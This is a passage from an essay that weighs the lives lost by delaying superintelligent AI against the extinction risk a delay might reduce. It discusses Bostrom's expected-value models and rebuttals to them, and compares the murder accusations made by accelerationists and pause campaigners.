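The claim that delaying AI would lead to preventable deaths deserves a serious answer, apart from the accusation of killing. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. If AI would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to 60 million preventable deaths. To prevent as many expected deaths among people now alive, the delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a cut of about 0.075 points would be enough.

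A short delay is therefore easy to justify if it makes AI even slightly safer, but a long one has to make it much safer. By this calculation, if AI would end all deaths, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by roughly 7.5 percentage points. Someone who puts that risk at 5 per cent could not justify the delay even if it removed the risk entirely. Someone who accepts Scott Alexander's lower estimate of 20 per cent would have to believe that the delay removed more than a third of the risk. Yudkowsky has said that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years, and a delay that long would have to cut the risk by more than 22 points. He would think it justified, since he believes extinction is nearly certain without that work.

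This sum counts deaths but leaves out how many years of life each person loses. That omission matters little if AI would keep everyone young, but a lot if it would only improve ordinary medicine. Suppose the six million people AI saved each year were mostly old and gained ten years each, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person. The break-even figure would then fall from 0.075 percentage points to about 0.02. The sum also leaves out people not yet born, which makes delay look worse than it is.

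The sum leaves out other considerations that favour speed. AI might relieve poverty and pain even where it saves no lives, and it might help to prevent pandemics or wars. The sum also relies on the assumption that a delay makes AI safer. A badly designed pause could make it more dangerous, for instance by driving the work into secret military projects.

### "Astronomical Waste"

Counting future people changes the answer. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) started from what looks like an overwhelming case for speed. He supposed that humanity could one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, with 10 billion people around each of some 10 trillion stars. Every second of delay would then lose more than 10 trillion potential human lives.

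He nevertheless concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about safety. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any realistic delay would last for years or decades. If the future could last for more than a billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years, or one percent of that time. By this reasoning, Andreessen's 60 million deaths a year would carry little weight in the calculation.

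Bostrom saw that people who care only about those who exist now, or will exist anyway, could not reason this way. They would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

Barnett rejects the appeal to the far future, pointing out that people almost never demand it outside debates about AI. That is a fair complaint about calculations involving 10 trillion lives a second, but someone who doubts that anyone will settle the Virgo Supercluster can still think her great-grandchildren matter. Counting just three future generations, each as large as today's population, would cut the break-even figure for a delay to a quarter.

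Part of the 2003 argument does help the accelerationists. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, so a permanent ban on superintelligence might qualify. wolajacy worries about this, arguing that recent progress depends on a surge of investment, that investors are easily scared off, and that a pause now would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump from which the field would struggle to recover.

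Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that people would stop developing AI for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to someone on fire who refuses water for fear of never getting warm again. Andreessen's favourite example seems to support her. He blames excessive caution for America's failure to build the 1,000 nuclear plants that Richard Nixon wanted by 2000, but he also says that the country can build them "anytime we decide we want to". A delay of half a century is tiny compared with 10 million years, but most people who were adults when it began would die before it ended.

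### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's 2026 paper sets future generations aside and asks what timing of superintelligence would be best for everyone now alive. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

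In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, and a superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If AI added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

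It would be easy to misuse the 97 per cent figure. It comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever, but Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building a superintelligence eventually. He therefore also models how long to wait. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and a much lower rate m₁ after it, while safety work shrinks an initial risk p at a rate r. The best time to launch is

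t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. In most of his examples the best delay is no more than a few years.

Bostrom's assumption that people die at a constant 2.5 per cent a year, chosen to give them 40 more years on average, makes waiting look much more harmful than it is. The real rate is about 0.75 per cent, less than a third of that, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. Suppose that the initial risk is 20 per cent and that safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. The formula then gives a delay of about eight months with Bostrom's death rate and about eleven years with the real one. The correct figure would be somewhat lower, because today's population would grow older and die faster while it waited, but it would still be years.

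Bostrom sums up the paper as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would develop capable systems quickly, then be prepared to pause before fully deploying them, since researchers learn most about safety when they have the real system to test. This makes him more cautious than Andreessen, who opposes "any deceleration". Bostrom also lists ways a push for a pause could backfire, including that some people "become radicalized or violent". This is close to Weiss-Blatt's warning, but Bostrom offers it only as a possibility.

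Bostrom says that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't by itself support any policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still read it as a case for accelerationism, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison loosely to suggest that speed is good. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that this way of judging the matter is correct, or endorse it all things considered. Anyone who cites the paper to show that campaigners for a pause are killing people should mention that reply.

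### The same standard for both accusations

Andreessen's line about murder and Stop AI's talk of "attempted murder" both assign blame, and the broad definition of stochastic terrorism would cover either one if someone who cited it carried out an attack. Andreessen's line is also hard to defend under the narrower definitions, because campaigners for a pause are not murderers even if the pause would lead to millions of deaths. Forecasting that delay will cause deaths is as legitimate as forecasting extinction, and people can make either forecast without accusing anyone of a crime.

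Stop AI's accusation is worse in some ways, because the group aimed it at one company and kept repeating it, while Andreessen named nobody. But Andreessen is a famous investor with a far larger audience, and he would have lost nothing by leaving the word out.

Krishnan's argument about the "logical outcome" of a belief applies to Andreessen too. If delaying AI by a year amounts to murdering up to 60 million people, someone could conclude that it is right to kill the leaders of PauseAI before they get their way. No sensible person thinks Andreessen is committed to this. He could answer that such an attack would be wrong and achieve nothing, and that he wants to win through argument and politics. Yudkowsky gives the same answers, and an accelerationist who would accept them from Andreessen should accept them from Yudkowsky too.

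No attack on an advocate of a pause seems to have been publicly linked to the manifesto or to the claim that slowing AI kills. Some threats may have gone unreported, since a threat to a volunteer gets much less attention than one to Altman. Some opponents have attacked reputations instead. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismissed that forecast but complained that people were lying about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence. These attacks were unfair to Coxon, but they weren't violent and have no obvious connection to Andreessen's claim.

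The best-known incidents, the firebombing of Altman's home and Kirchner's alleged threat, both involved people who feared AI. AI executives therefore need more protection, and anyone who calls them murderers today has had a much clearer warning than Andreessen had in 2023. But two incidents are weak evidence of whose language is more dangerous. If attacks on each side were equally likely, two independent incidents would both target the AI industry one time in four. The number of attacks also doesn't make either accusation of murder more accurate.

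There are better reasons to expect more violence from people who fear extinction. Such a person may think his family will die soon, that a handful of executives are to blame, and that the executives are winning. Someone who thinks delay kills has less cause for despair, because companies keep building more capable systems and the White House refuses to pause. That could change if governments banned frontier AI. A man with a dying daughter might then decide that a few regulators and campaigners were keeping a cure from her, that time was running out, and that this was, as Andreessen put it, a form of murder.
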